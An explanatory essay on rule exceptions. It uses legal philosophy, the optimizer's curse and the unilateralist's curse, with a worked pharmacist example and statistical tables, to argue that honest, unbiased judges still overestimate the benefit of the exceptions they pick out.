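# Why claims that a rule should not apply tend to overstate the benefit: the optimizer's curse and the unilateralist's curse

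## What is being claimed when someone says a rule should not apply?

An exception claim is the judgment that someone should depart from a rule in a case it covers, because doing so would do more good than following it. A motorist who drives through a red light at an empty junction at four in the morning acts on one. So does an official who waives a deadline for a family in trouble. People who make such claims usually think the rule is a good one, but they are relying on an estimate of the good that breaking it would do in this case, and that estimate may be wrong.

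Two results about decisions under uncertainty bear on how wrong a claim that a rule should not apply is likely to be. The optimizer's curse is that an option chosen for its high estimated value is, on average, worth less than the estimate. The unilateralist's curse is that when any one of several people can act alone, harmful acts happen too often, because the most optimistic person decides. Neither result assumes that anybody is selfish or dishonest. The first applies to exceptions because they are a small selection from many ordinary cases, and the second because one willing person can often make an exception alone.

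### Why a good rule gives the wrong answer in some cases

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, treats a rule as a generalization that serves some further purpose, the rule's background reason (his term is "background justification"). The rule fits that reason only roughly. A minimum driving age of sixteen exists to keep irresponsible drivers off the road, but some fifteen-year-olds are careful and some adults are reckless. A restaurant's "no dogs" rule shuts out a well-behaved guide dog and, read literally, lets in a bear. Lawyers call a rule over-inclusive where it covers cases that its reason does not, and under-inclusive where it misses cases that its reason does cover. The exception claims discussed here are about over-inclusion. Schauer holds that a generalization is a real rule, rather than a rule of thumb, only when people treat it as a reason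 to act even where it fits badly.

In *The Deceptive Nature of Rules*, Larry Alexander and Emily Sherwin (1994) use road safety to explain why an authority might want people to follow a rule even when doing so achieves nothing in a particular case. The authority could simply order people to drive safely, but it may get safer roads by ordering them to stop at intersections, because individual drivers make mistakes that the authority can avoid when it designs the rule. Drivers lack data on how much traffic uses the crossing, they overrate their own interests, and they may refuse to do their part in a joint effort unless they know that others will do theirs. A stop rule will make some people stop unnecessarily, but it can still work better than leaving each driver to judge when stopping is worthwhile.

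A driver at an intersection knows that the rule to stop exists for safety, and she can see that the road is empty in both directions. If the authority presents the rule as good advice, a rational driver will check the advice against what she sees, and the errors the rule was meant to prevent will return. Some drivers will deviate correctly, and possibly more will deviate incorrectly. So the authority does best if drivers treat "stop at intersections" as what Alexander and Sherwin call a serious rule, one that settles what to do in every case it covers. They say that the rule-maker then in effect lies to the public, since stopping is not the right choice every time. Announcing the rule does change the driver's reasons a little, because other people now expect her to stop and a violation damages that expectation. This brings the rule closer to its background reason, but the two still don't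 fully coincide.

In *The Gap*, Alexander (1991) named the difference that can arise between the best act in a particular case, once every reason has been counted, and the act that it is wise for our rules to demand. Alexander argues that writing the missing exception into the rule may not help, because people may then apply the exception wrongly more often than rightly. A fully general exception ("follow this rule unless the reasons against following it are stronger") doesn't help either, because it returns everyone to judging case by case and leaves the rule with almost no value as a rule.

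This account has to explain why people who are too fallible to judge single cases can be trusted to write the rules. Alexander thinks the explanation is probably that rule-writers have more expertise or better conditions for deciding. Someone drafting a traffic code has accident figures and months to think, while a driver at an intersection has about two seconds. This seems right for driving, but it is less convincing when the person on the spot knows a great deal that the rule-writer could not have known, which is when claims to an exception sound most reasonable.

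### Hurd and Moore on what to do about it

Philosophers disagree about how someone in the gap should act. The legal theorist Heidi Hurd gives the least deferential answer. In *Why You Should Be A Law-Abiding Anarchist (Except When You Shouldn't)* (2005), she argues that a rule has no weight beyond the reasons for following it. If a person has counted all of those reasons and the balance still favors breaking the rule, the fact that it is a rule matters no more than "the breaking of a stick".

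Hurd still sees many reasons to follow rules. People are often unsure what morality requires, and rules can reflect the experience of generations. Others may copy a justified violation in circumstances where it is not justified (Hurd does not jaywalk when her children are with her). People also rely on each other's compliance, and coordination, democratic decisions and equal treatment have value. She thinks these reasons add up to a pretty law-abiding life. But she denies that, because a rule is generally worth following, people should follow it even when they can see that it fails in a particular case.

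Hurd addresses the standard objection that people who re-examine a rule every time they meet it will break it more often than they should. She replies that the danger of a mistaken violation on some other day is irrelevant to whether a violation is right today. When people do break a rule wrongly, she says, others should punish them, and they will learn from it.

The philosopher G. E. Moore made a much older argument for the opposite view in *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903). He grants that breaking an established rule will probably be best in some cases, since nobody can show that a kind of action has the better results in every case. But he denies that an individual can ever be justified in assuming that his own case is one of these exceptions. If keeping the rule is useful in a large majority of cases, then breaking it in any particular case is probably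 wrong. Against that probability the individual has only his own judgment of the effects, and knowledge of effects and their value is very uncertain. Moore adds that this judgment will usually favor something the person wants. He concludes that although we may be sure exceptions exist, "we can never know which those cases are", and so we ought never to break the rule.

Suppose a rule is right in 950 cases out of 1,000, and a person identifies both ordinary cases and exceptions with 90% accuracy. She will spot 45 of the 50 real exceptions, but she will also mistake 95 ordinary cases for exceptions. Fewer than a third of her 140 exception claims are correct, although she is a good judge by any normal standard. If her accuracy rises to 99%, roughly five in six of her claims are correct. Half are correct when her accuracy is 95%, the same as the share of cases in which the rule is right. Moore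 makes nearly the same comparison, between the probability that the rule is useful in a case and the probability that we judge rightly in thinking it is not.

So the comparison is sound, at least in this simple set-up, but it does not follow that one should never break the rule. That would follow only if nobody's judgment were ever more reliable than the rule, and Moore asserts something close to that without measuring it. He also counts right and wrong calls without considering how much is at stake in each, and a rare exception might save a life. His advice is also narrower than the famous conclusion suggests, because he gives it without reservation only for rules that are both generally useful and generally practiced.

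Hurd and Moore disagree about where the error lies. Hurd answers a worry about other occasions, while Moore worries that the present judgment, "this is an exception," may itself be mistaken, however sincerely it is made. Hurd has room for this point, since fear of one's own moral error comes first on her list, but she presents it as a reason to look to rules for guidance when in doubt. The harder case is a person who should be in doubt but isn't. Even someone who agrees with Hurd that rules have no weight of their own still needs to know how far to trust an estimate that favors breaking one.

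The wider dispute remains open. Sherwin (2016), in *The Importance of 'The Gap'*, judged the problem unresolved after twenty-five years, while Hurd (2018), in *Larry Alexander and "the Gap"*, gave reasons to think it might yet be solved. The two selection effects do not depend on who is right.

### The pharmacist, and the terms

Suppose a rule forbids pharmacists from dispensing a certain drug without a prescription. The reason behind the rule is to protect patients from drugs that would harm them and to keep the drug away from people who would misuse it.

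Real pharmacists often meet the gap in this rule. The Lund Report, a news outlet, describes the case of Kevin Houdeshell, who ran out of insulin over the New Year's holiday with an expired prescription. The law barred the pharmacist from supplying him without speaking to a physician. Houdeshell could not reach his doctor, so he left without insulin, even though going without it can be fatal. It is hard to see how the rule served its purpose there. A case in *Moral dilemmas of community pharmacists*, a study of pharmacists' own accounts, is much less clear. Just before closing time, a man showed a pharmacist a photograph of an oxycodone prescription on his phone. He said his father had just come home from hospital in severe pain and he could not fetch the original in time. He may well have been telling the truth, but someone who wanted opioids for another purpose could have brought the same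 photograph and told the same story. Pharmacists in the study found such requests hard partly because they did not have enough clinical information.

Some legal systems have written exceptions that cover some of these requests. *Clinical and other specialty services offered by pharmacists in the community* describes a 2016 Israeli regulation that lets a pharmacist with two years' experience supply a previously prescribed drug without a prescription, after questioning the patient, if the drug is not on the controlled list. A pharmacist who does this is following the rules, so she is not claiming that a rule should not apply. The example concerns requests that no written exception covers. In Britain, such a request may involve a controlled drug, and supplying one unlawfully is a criminal offense. *Development and validation of a questionnaire to measure moral distress* reports focus groups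 in which pharmacists felt confident that a request for such a drug was legitimate.

The example has two versions. In one, one pharmacist sees many patients without prescriptions over a year and decides which, if any, deserve an exception. In the other, one patient can ask several pharmacists in turn, and any of them can grant an exception.

The net benefit of departing, $\mu$, is the true value of dispensing to a given patient minus the true value of refusing. It covers everything that matters, including the effects on Hurd's list, such as setting a bad example for colleagues. If $\mu$ is negative, the pharmacist should keep the rule. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces a definition of the true value as the expected value one would calculate with unlimited time, money and computing power. Handing opioids to a stranger can therefore have a negative $\mu$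 even if, by luck, no harm comes of it.

Nobody behind a counter can do that analysis. The pharmacist has an estimate, $V$, which equals the true value plus an error:

$$V = \mu + \varepsilon$$

The error $\varepsilon$ is random. It is sometimes positive, when she thinks too well of dispensing, and sometimes negative. Its typical size is the standard deviation $\sigma$, so a pharmacist with full medical records has a smaller $\sigma$ than one with a photograph on a phone. An estimate is unbiased if the errors average zero over all the cases judged, whatever the true values are:

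$$E[V \mid \mu] = \mu$$

Suppose $\mu$ is −1 for some patient, on any scale that combines benefits and harms. With an error of +1.5, the pharmacist's estimate is +0.5 and she wrongly dispenses. With an error of −1.5, her estimate is −2.5 and she rightly refuses, though she underestimates the request's value. The two estimates average −1, which is correct, but only the higher one leads her to break the rule. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use the same set-up for several agents who judge one act. They write $V^*$ for the true value and assume that the agents' errors are independent of one another.

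The prior is what there is reason to believe about $\mu$, across cases of this kind, before anyone looks at the particular patient. It has mean $m$ and standard deviation $\tau$. If the prescription rule is a good one, $m$ is negative, since refusing is right for the typical patient who turns up without a prescription. The standard deviation $\tau$ measures how much patients differ, and if it is large, there can be real exceptions even when $m$ is well below zero. It is distinct from $\sigma$, which measures how much the judge errs. A perfect judge would have a $\sigma$ of zero but face the same $\tau$ as everyone else. In these terms, Moore's "general probability" is a statement about the prior, and his point about uncertain effects is a claim that $\sigma$ is large.

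A selection effect is a distortion caused by which cases or agents someone picks out, rather than by how each was judged. Ben-Haim's example is the best grade out of several exams. Even if every exam is fair and fairly marked, a student who reports only her best grade will tend to look better than she is.

Motivated bias, by contrast, is error in the direction the person judging would like, as when a pharmacist talks herself into believing a story because she does not want to lose a regular customer. Her estimates would then be too high on average even before any selection. Writers on rules usually mention both kinds of error. Hooker (2020), in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, argues that ignorance and plain miscalculation are problems for people who decide by working out consequences, and lists as a separate problem that people underestimate harm to others from acts that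 benefit themselves.

Real pharmacists presumably have some motivated bias, but the argument about selection assumes judges who are honest, want what is best for patients and the public, and make unbiased estimates. Bostrom and colleagues make the same assumption and stress that the unilateralist's curse can arise without self-interest or bias in the individual estimates. The assumption is generous to people who want an exception, who are usually accused of flattering themselves and defended as sincere. If even honest, unbiased judges overstate the benefit in the cases they pick out, sincerity is not much of a defense, and any motivated bias makes the overstatement worse.

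## Why do the cases picked out as exceptions look better than they are?

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named a problem in decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of each option open to a client and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Clients who follow this advice should expect to get less, on average, than the estimated value, even if the estimates are unbiased.

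An option can have the highest estimate because it is good or because the error in its estimate happened to be favorable. Choosing the highest estimate selects for both, so even if the errors average zero across all the options, the estimates for the chosen ones are too high on average.

### The proof

The proof, which Ben-Haim sets out in a few lines, assumes only that the estimates are unbiased. Let $c$ be the option someone chooses because it has the highest estimate, and let $b$ be the option that is truly best. They may or may not be the same option. The estimate for $c$ is at least as high as the estimate for $b$, since otherwise the person would have chosen $b$. The true value of $c$ is no higher than the true value of $b$, since $b$ is the best. Together these give

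$$V_c - \mu_c \;\ge\; V_b - \mu_b$$

The left side is the disappointment, meaning the amount by which the chosen option falls short of its estimate. The right side is the error in the estimate of the truly best option. Which option is truly best depends only on the true values, so nobody picked $b$ for its error, and that error averages zero. The disappointment must therefore average zero or more:

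$$E[V_c - \mu_c \mid \mu] \;\ge\; E[V_b - \mu_b \mid \mu] = 0$$

The overestimate of the chosen option averages zero only if the truly best option always gets the highest estimate. The proof doesn't require the errors to follow a bell curve, be equally large for every option, or be independent. It gives the direction of the effect but not its size.

### How large the disappointment is

Smith and Winkler's simplest example, which Ben-Haim reprints, has three options that are all worth zero. The estimates of their values are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so someone who picks that option expects 0.85 on average and gets zero. This disappointment scales with the standard deviation of the estimates, so with three equal options it averages 85% of that standard deviation.

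The expected disappointment grows with the number of options, though at a slowing rate. It is 0.56 standard deviations with two options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. With thirty it is about 2, according to a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig quoted in the web essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. If thirty families with equally weak cases ask an official who can waive only one deadline this year, the strongest-looking case will look about two standard deviations better than it is.

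Equal options are the worst case, because even perfect estimates of them would be the same. If the options really differ, the best one is more likely to be chosen for its true value. Smith and Winkler examined this with three options worth $-\Delta$, 0 and $+\Delta$, again with a standard deviation of one in the estimates. The results they printed in 2006 were wrong because of an error in their simulation, which a consultant named Tim Nieman pointed out to them. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives new figures, some of which appear here beside the old ones.

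| Separation between options (Δ) | Disappointment as printed in 2006 | Corrected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

The old figures still circulate, for example in Ben-Haim's 2019 notes, and they make the problem look much milder than it is. On the old figures, about a quarter of the disappointment remains when the options differ by as much as the typical error, but the corrected figure is nearly two thirds.

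The errors may also be related. Smith and Winkler consider two equally good options whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, and the chooser will pick an option with such an estimate. If the errors always go the same way, the chance is 50% and the chosen estimate is right on average. So an error shared by both options adds nothing to the disappointment that comes from choosing between them.

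### From the best option to any option that looks good enough

People who make exceptions usually judge each case on its own rather than ranking the cases and picking the best. The pharmacist considers each request as it arrives and asks whether dispensing would do more good than refusing, that is, whether $V$ is above zero.

An option chosen because its estimate passes a threshold also tends to turn out worse than estimated. Marks (2013), in *The Satisficer's Curse*, named this effect after satisficing, which means settling for whatever is good enough. He regards it as the most general member of a family that includes the optimizer's curse and the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overrated the prize. Rasmusen (1992), in *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition*, traces the observation to work on corporate finance from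 the 1970s, which noted that the estimates for adopted projects will look overoptimistic because firms don't adopt projects with low estimates.

Marks defines the effect for a positive threshold, but Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Optimism bias in project appraisal*, prove that any threshold that lets some projects through and stops others leads to overestimation. They write about roads and railways, but their model fits exceptions well. It applies even when other factors, such as an official's workload or mood, also influence his decision. As long as a higher estimate makes him more likely to grant a waiver, the waivers he grants will be worth less on average than he thought.

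Consider only the patients for whom dispensing has a true value of −1, with a standard deviation of 1 in the pharmacist's errors. She should refuse all of them. She will claim an exception for any whose error is greater than +1, and that happens 16% of the time. *Bayesian methods to overcome the winner's curse in genetic studies* gives a formula for how far estimates that pass a threshold are too high on average. With the threshold at zero, it becomes

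$$\text{average overestimate} = \sigma \, \frac{\phi(-\mu/\sigma)}{1 - \Phi(-\mu/\sigma)}$$

where $\phi$ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and $\Phi$ is the area to the left of that point. For these patients the overestimate comes to about 1.5. The ones she wrongly supplies look to her, on average, like +0.5.

Among patients with a true value of +1, who really are exceptions, she recognizes 84% and overestimates those by only 0.29 on average. The overestimate is small because a good case can pass with almost any error. A bad case needs a large favorable error to pass, so the claimed exceptions that should never have been made tend to be the most exaggerated. Eliasson and Fosgerau prove that this pattern holds generally when the error adds to the true value.

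### A year of requests

In practice the pharmacist sees a mix of patients and doesn't know anyone's true value. Suppose 1,000 people ask her for the drug without a prescription over a year. Their true values have a prior mean $m$ of −1, so the rule is right for the typical patient, and a standard deviation $\tau$ of 1. Her errors also have a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 1. About 159 of the 1,000 patients are real exceptions.

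Her estimates vary more than the true values do, because they contain both the real differences between patients and her errors. Their standard deviation is

$$s = \sqrt{\tau^2 + \sigma^2} = \sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$$

About 24% of the estimates come out above zero, so she claims roughly 240 exceptions. The average estimate and the average true value in those cases are

$$E[V \mid V>0] = m + s\lambda \approx +0.83$$

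$$E[\mu \mid V>0] = m + \frac{\tau^2}{s}\lambda \approx -0.08$$

where $\lambda = \phi(-m/s)\,/\,[1-\Phi(-m/s)] \approx 1.30$. In words, the patients she picks out look 1.83 better than the average patient. Half of the variance in her estimates comes from real differences and half from error, so only half of that advantage is real. The other half is luck, and without it these patients fall just below zero.

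Her estimates for the year would add up to about 200 units of good, but her exceptions actually did about 20 units of harm. About 108 of the 240 exceptions, or 45%, were right. A colleague who never made an exception would have done slightly better, and one with perfect judgment would have gained about 83 units.

| Prior mean | Her decision | Share of patients | Average estimate | Average true value |
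|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | claims an exception | 24% | +0.83 | −0.08 |
| −1 | follows the rule | 76% | −1.58 | −1.29 |
| 0 | claims an exception | 50% | +1.13 | +0.56 |
| 0 | follows the rule | 50% | −1.13 | −0.56 |

The patients she picks out are much better candidates than the ones she turns away, with an average true value of −0.08 against −1.29. Eliasson and Fosgerau similarly prove that projects chosen on noisy estimates still do better on average than projects chosen at random. But the pharmacist's alternative is to refuse rather than choose patients at random. Refusing has a value of zero by definition, and the patients she selects average slightly below zero.

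In the 76% of cases where she follows the rule, her estimates are too low by 0.29 on average. Her errors average zero over all 1,000 patients, so these underestimates must balance the overestimates in the other cases. They are smaller because they are spread over three times as many patients. *Transposed Conditionals, Shrinkage, and Direct and Indirect Unbiasedness* (Senn, 2008) reports the same pattern in a simulation of 100,000 clinical trials with unbiased measurements. In the quarter of trials with a significant early result, that result averaged 1.38, while the true effect averaged 1.16. In the rest, the early result averaged −0.46 and the true effect −0.39.

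The pharmacist's overestimates and underestimates cancel out across her estimates, but their effects on her decisions do not. If she thinks a request is worth −1.6 when it is really worth −1.3, she is still right to refuse it. Underestimates do harm only when they lead her to refuse a real exception, which happens to about 51 of her patients. She will seldom hear about that harm.

She also tends to overestimate requests that she narrowly refuses. Rasmusen shows that, for well-behaved distributions, an estimate tends to be too high when it is above the prior mean and too low when it is below. Here the prior mean is −1, so a request she refuses because she puts it at −0.2 probably looks better than it is too.

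### When overestimation does harm

The lower half of the table describes a weaker rule, which is right only about half the time. The pharmacist claims an exception for half of her patients and still overestimates the benefit by about 0.56 on average. But the true benefit also averages +0.56, so she gets half of what she expected and was right to make these exceptions as a group.

So overestimation does not by itself make exceptions harmful. Thaler (1988) draws the same distinction for auctions of oil tracts. The winning company may pay more than the tract is worth and lose money, or it may only find that the tract is worth less than its expert said, in which case it can still make a profit. A pharmacist with $m = 0$ is in the second position, and one with $m = -1$ makes a loss.

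The difference comes from the quality of the rule, since her skill is the same in both versions. Rasmusen's model of a firm is similar. The firm knows what its present policy is worth, but it can only estimate the value of new policies, which are worse on average. He points out that the case for caution would disappear if the firm were equally unsure about its present policy. The worry about exceptions is therefore greatest when the rule has a long record of working well. Someone who wants to set aside a new, untested rule still overestimates the benefit, but has much less reason to think that the true benefit is negative.

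A stricter threshold can improve the average exception while making the overestimate larger. Suppose a colleague with the same skill and the same patients ($m = -1$) claims an exception only when her estimate is above 0.5. She makes exceptions for 14% of patients instead of 24%. Their average benefit is +1.23 by her estimate and +0.11 in truth, so her exceptions do some good. But the gap between estimate and truth has grown from about 0.9 to about 1.1. Eliasson and Fosgerau prove that a higher threshold always enlarges the overestimate and never lowers the average quality of the exceptions. Someone who rarely makes exceptions may well be making better ones, but she is wrong if she takes their rarity as a sign that her estimates of them are accurate.

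This can mislead people who try to learn from experience. *Naive Calibration*, a 2022 economics paper, considers an entrepreneur whose estimates are unbiased but who has records only of the projects she accepted. In those records, the estimated returns are higher on average than the actual ones, so she starts requiring a higher estimate before she accepts a project. This widens the gap in her later records, and she raises the requirement again. A pharmacist who follows up only the patients she supplied could go through the same cycle. Her exceptions would disappoint her, but she would be wrong to conclude that she overestimates patients in general.

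### The person with only one case

Most people who claim an exception haven't sifted through 1,000 requests. A pharmacist who meets one such patient in her whole career may fairly object that she didn't select anything, and that her estimate for this one case was unbiased and came out at +0.83.

Senn answers this in his article. For a given true value, an unbiased estimate is right on average. This doesn't imply what the pharmacist needs, which is that the true values behind a given estimate average out to that estimate. Senn compares the mistake to concluding that all Europeans are Greeks because all Greeks are Europeans. He adds that the problem would remain if every scientist were an "experimental saint", and he thinks that people put too much blame on the habit of picking out significant results.

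Her estimate of +0.83 could belong to a patient worth +2 whom she judged too harshly, or to a patient worth −0.3 whom she judged too kindly. The two errors are about the same size, so they are about equally likely. But with a prior mean of −1, patients worth −0.3 are far more common than patients worth +2. When she weighs all the possibilities this way, the expected true value is −0.08, and it would be the same if she had never seen another patient. (How far to lower an estimate for this reason is the question of shrinkage.) The expected value depends on the group her patient comes from. She may have reasons to think he comes from an unusual group, but she needs reasons beyond the high estimate itself.

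Rasmusen's result about estimates above the prior mean assumes that the true values are evenly spread or form a symmetrical distribution with a single peak, and he shows that it can fail otherwise. Suppose the pharmacist's patients are of two kinds, a large group worth −2 and a small group worth +3, perhaps people who have run out of insulin. If she estimates a patient at +2, with the usual error of 1, he almost certainly belongs to the second group. Her estimate is then too low, and she would be wrong to discount it. Some exceptions are this clear. She still overestimates the benefit on average across all her claims, because they include a few patients from the large group whose estimates were high by chance.

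### Why uncertain cases get through more often

The examples so far give every case the same amount of error, but in practice some patients are much better documented than others.

Suppose making an exception would be worth −1 for each of two patients. The chance that she wrongly claims an exception is 16% if the error in her estimate has $\sigma = 1$, and 37% if it has $\sigma = 3$. If she sees equal numbers of both kinds, about 70% of her false claims will come from the cases she knows less about. More error also makes her miss more good exceptions. When an exception would be worth +1, the chance that she spots it falls from 84% to 63%.

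With the full mixture of patients ($m = -1$, $\tau = 1$) and $\sigma = 3$, she claims an exception in 38% of cases. The average estimated value of these exceptions is +2.19, but their average true value is −0.68. Estimates above +2 are ten times as common among poorly documented patients as among well documented ones, although the patients themselves are no different. If she sees equal numbers of each, about nine in ten of the exceptions with estimates above +2 will be for poorly documented patients, whose cases she can barely judge.

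van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, prove a related result about research. Scientists who look only at statistically significant findings overestimate the size of the effects, and the overestimate is relatively larger in studies with low power, meaning studies with a small chance of detecting a real effect.

A reader's comment under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins, each labelled with an estimate of how many coins it holds. The first box's label, 50, is exact. The other nine labels may be off by as much as 20 either way, and they are 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. Anyone who goes by the labels takes the box marked 60. The commenter had put 45 coins in each of the nine uncertain boxes, so the exact box was the best choice. Here the error leads to the wrong choice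 as well as to disappointment, because only the uncertain boxes could be overestimated.

A well-established rule is like the exact box because people know roughly what following it achieves, but the value of departing from it often depends on facts nobody has checked.

### Cases, ways of departing, and arguments

So far the pharmacist has been selecting among cases, choosing some patients from many. Two other kinds of selection can happen within a single case and can inflate an estimate before anyone compares it with a threshold.

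There is often more than one way to depart from a rule. When the man shows the pharmacist a photograph of his father's oxycodone prescription, she could supply the full amount, enough for one night, or enough to last until he brings the original. If she estimates the value of each option and takes the highest, she is choosing in the way Smith and Winkler describe. The options differ in value, since a night's supply can do less damage than a month's, and this limits the disappointment, as their corrected figures show. The errors in her estimates are also related, because if she wrongly believes the prescription is genuine, all three estimates will be too high.

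A shared error of this kind adds little to the disappointment from choosing among the three, but it still makes all three look better relative to refusing, which is the alternative that matters. So a pharmacist who has carefully worked out the safest way to make an exception may have learned very little about whether to make one.

She may also choose among arguments for departing. She could reason from the father's pain, the man's manner, how rarely such stories have proved false in her experience, or the low risk of a small dose. If each argument gives her a separate unbiased estimate of the same true value, going by the most favorable one is exactly like choosing among equal options, which is the worst case. Suppose the true value is −1, so she ought to refuse, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. A single argument then favors dispensing 16% of the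 time. The chance that at least one does is 40% with three arguments and 82% with ten. The highest of the ten estimates averages +0.54.

If she averaged the ten arguments instead, she would be wrong about once in a thousand such cases. Thinking of more arguments makes her more reliable if she counts them all, but less reliable if she counts only those that persuaded her. Real arguments overlap, so ten of them carry less information than ten independent ones, and both figures are too extreme. Both effects remain, though, unless the arguments share all their errors.

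Selection among arguments is probably the hardest kind to notice. A pharmacist can count the patients she has seen and usually knows which ways of helping she considered, but she is less likely to remember the arguments she tried and dropped. She can select arguments this way without wanting a particular answer, if she keeps thinking while the case for an exception seems weak and stops once it seems strong. Someone who hears only the final argument can't tell whether it was the first she thought of or the tenth, and if it was the tenth, it deserves much less trust.

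## Why is the person who acts alone likely to be the most mistaken?

So far, one pharmacist has judged every request. In the other version of the example, a patient she turns away can take the same request to other pharmacies, and he needs only one pharmacist to agree.

All of these pharmacists are judging the same request, with the same true value, so their estimates differ only because their errors do. The pharmacist with the highest estimate must therefore have the most favorable error. By contrast, when one person chooses among several options, the option that looks best may really be better than the others.

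### The model

Bostrom and colleagues imagine $N$ agents who all want what is best for everyone. Any of them can carry out a certain act, and each will do so if her own estimate of its value is above zero. Let $F(x)$ be the chance that an agent's error is below $x$. If the act is harmful, so that $\mu$ is negative, an agent wrongly favors it when her error is greater than $-\mu$. She avoids that mistake with probability $F(-\mu)$. Because the errors are independent, all $N$ agents avoid it with probability $F(-\mu)^N$. The act happens unless they all do, so the probability of a wrongful act is

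$$P = 1 - F(-\mu)^N$$

Take again a patient whose request is worth −1, with a standard deviation of 1 in the errors. One pharmacist wrongly supplies him 16% of the time, as before. If he can ask four, the chance that at least one would supply him is 49.9%, and with twenty it is 97%. (The paper has the figure passing 50% at four agents, but its formula puts it just below.)

| Pharmacists he can ask | Wrongly supplied, request worth −0.5 | Wrongly supplied, request worth −1 | Wrongly supplied, request worth −2 | Average of the highest estimate, request worth −1 |
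|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 16% | 2% | −1.00 |
| 2 | 52% | 29% | 4% | −0.44 |
| 4 | 77% | 49.9% | 9% | +0.03 |
| 5 | 84% | 58% | 11% | +0.16 |
| 20 | 99.9% | 97% | 37% | +0.87 |

The pharmacists in the lower rows are no worse at judging than the one in the first. Twenty pharmacists are as safe with a request worth about −2.4 as one pharmacist is with a request worth −1. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, proves that the probability that someone acts keeps rising toward certainty as agents are added, unless the act is so bad that no possible error could make it look good.

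The same paper explains that the harm is confined to bad acts, because a bad act happens if even one person overrates it, while a good act is prevented only if everyone underrates it. If supplying the patient is worth +1, the chance that five pharmacists all refuse is about one in ten thousand. So a patient with a real emergency is much better off if he can ask several pharmacists.

Someone else in the group may have underrated the request by more than the person who acts overrated it. If five pharmacists judge a request whose true value is −1, and at least one of them would grant it, there is a 74% chance that the highest estimate is the furthest from the truth. With twenty pharmacists the chance is only 52%, because a group of that size usually also includes someone who is far too pessimistic. The pessimist's error does no harm, because refusing the request was the right decision.

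### The winner's curse

The idea comes from auctions. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, traces it to Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield who wrote in 1971 about bidding for drilling rights. They said that a company that had won a tract of seabed against 50 others should feel "ill". A tract is worth roughly the same to every company, so the winner is probably one whose experts overrated it.

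The effect can appear even when most people are too cautious. Bazerman and Samuelson, in *I Won the Auction But Don't Want the Prize*, auctioned jars of coins and other small objects to business students. Each jar was worth \$8. According to Thaler, the students' guesses averaged only \$5.13, but the winning bids averaged \$10.01, so the average winner lost about \$2. Bostrom and colleagues similarly argue that pessimism makes each agent less likely to act wrongly, and may in some cases happen to balance the curse, but the chance that somebody acts still grows with the size of the group.

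A bidder in an auction wants the prize only if it is worth the price to her, while the agents in the model of the unilateralist's curse ask whether an act would be good for everyone. This difference makes the agents' mistakes harder to notice. A company that overpays for an empty tract loses its own money and finds out when it drills, but when a pharmacist wrongly supplies a drug, other people bear most of the harm and she may never hear of it.

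The difference in aims also removes a reason for boldness. Thaler explains that when the winner pays what she bid, a bidder with more rivals has to bid more to win, but if she does win, she is more likely to have overrated the prize, which is a reason to bid less. Someone who cares only about the outcome gains nothing by being the one who acts, so she has only the reason for caution.

### Why a larger group can be both wiser and more dangerous

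Adding honest, competent judges makes a bad decision more likely when any one of them can act alone, although people usually expect a larger group to decide better. The best-known argument for that expectation is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, which concerns a yes-or-no question decided by majority vote. *Jury Theorems* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021) states the theorem for voters who are independent and who each have the same chance, above one half, of being right. Under those assumptions, the majority is more likely to be right as the group grows, and its chance of being right approaches 100%.

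Bostrom and colleagues describe this theorem in terms of a group's average estimate and call the unilateralist's curse its obverse. As a group grows, its members' errors increasingly cancel out, so the average estimate moves closer to the truth. But each new member is also another chance of an extreme error, so the highest estimate moves further above the truth.

If five pharmacists judge a request whose true value is −1, a majority would wrongly favor it about 3% of the time, and the average of their estimates would be above zero about 1% of the time. If any one of them can grant it, the chance that at least one will is 58%. With twenty pharmacists, that chance rises to 97%, while the average would be above zero only about four times in a million. Real pharmacists share some errors, which makes voting and averaging less reliable than these figures suggest. Still, the people and their information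 are the same in every case, so the danger comes from letting the most optimistic member decide.

### What has to be true for the curse to apply

The argument applies only when one person can settle the matter alone. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks institutions often prevent one person from having that power. He imagines a researcher whose computer search finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. Armstrong argues that the researcher should almost certainly pass it on, because drug development has many later stages designed to catch dangerous drugs. There is no such stage after a patient leaves a pharmacy with a bottle of pills.

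Armstrong worries most about rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, where society has few protections. Rare disasters also leave little data, so people have to rely on theoretical models and may reach very different conclusions, which corresponds to a large $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is 3 instead of 1, the chance that at least one of five people wrongly favors an act worth −1 rises from 58% to 90%.

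Bostrom and colleagues think the problem is milder if people can undo the act, though it doesn't disappear. Undoing a mistake uses resources, the damage may come before anyone notices, and people who disagree may keep reversing each other's decisions.

In the model, the act has the same value whoever performs it, but this may be false even in a pharmacy. If the fifth pharmacist has the patient's full medical history, she may be able to supply him more safely than the four who refused, and her high estimate may be correct.

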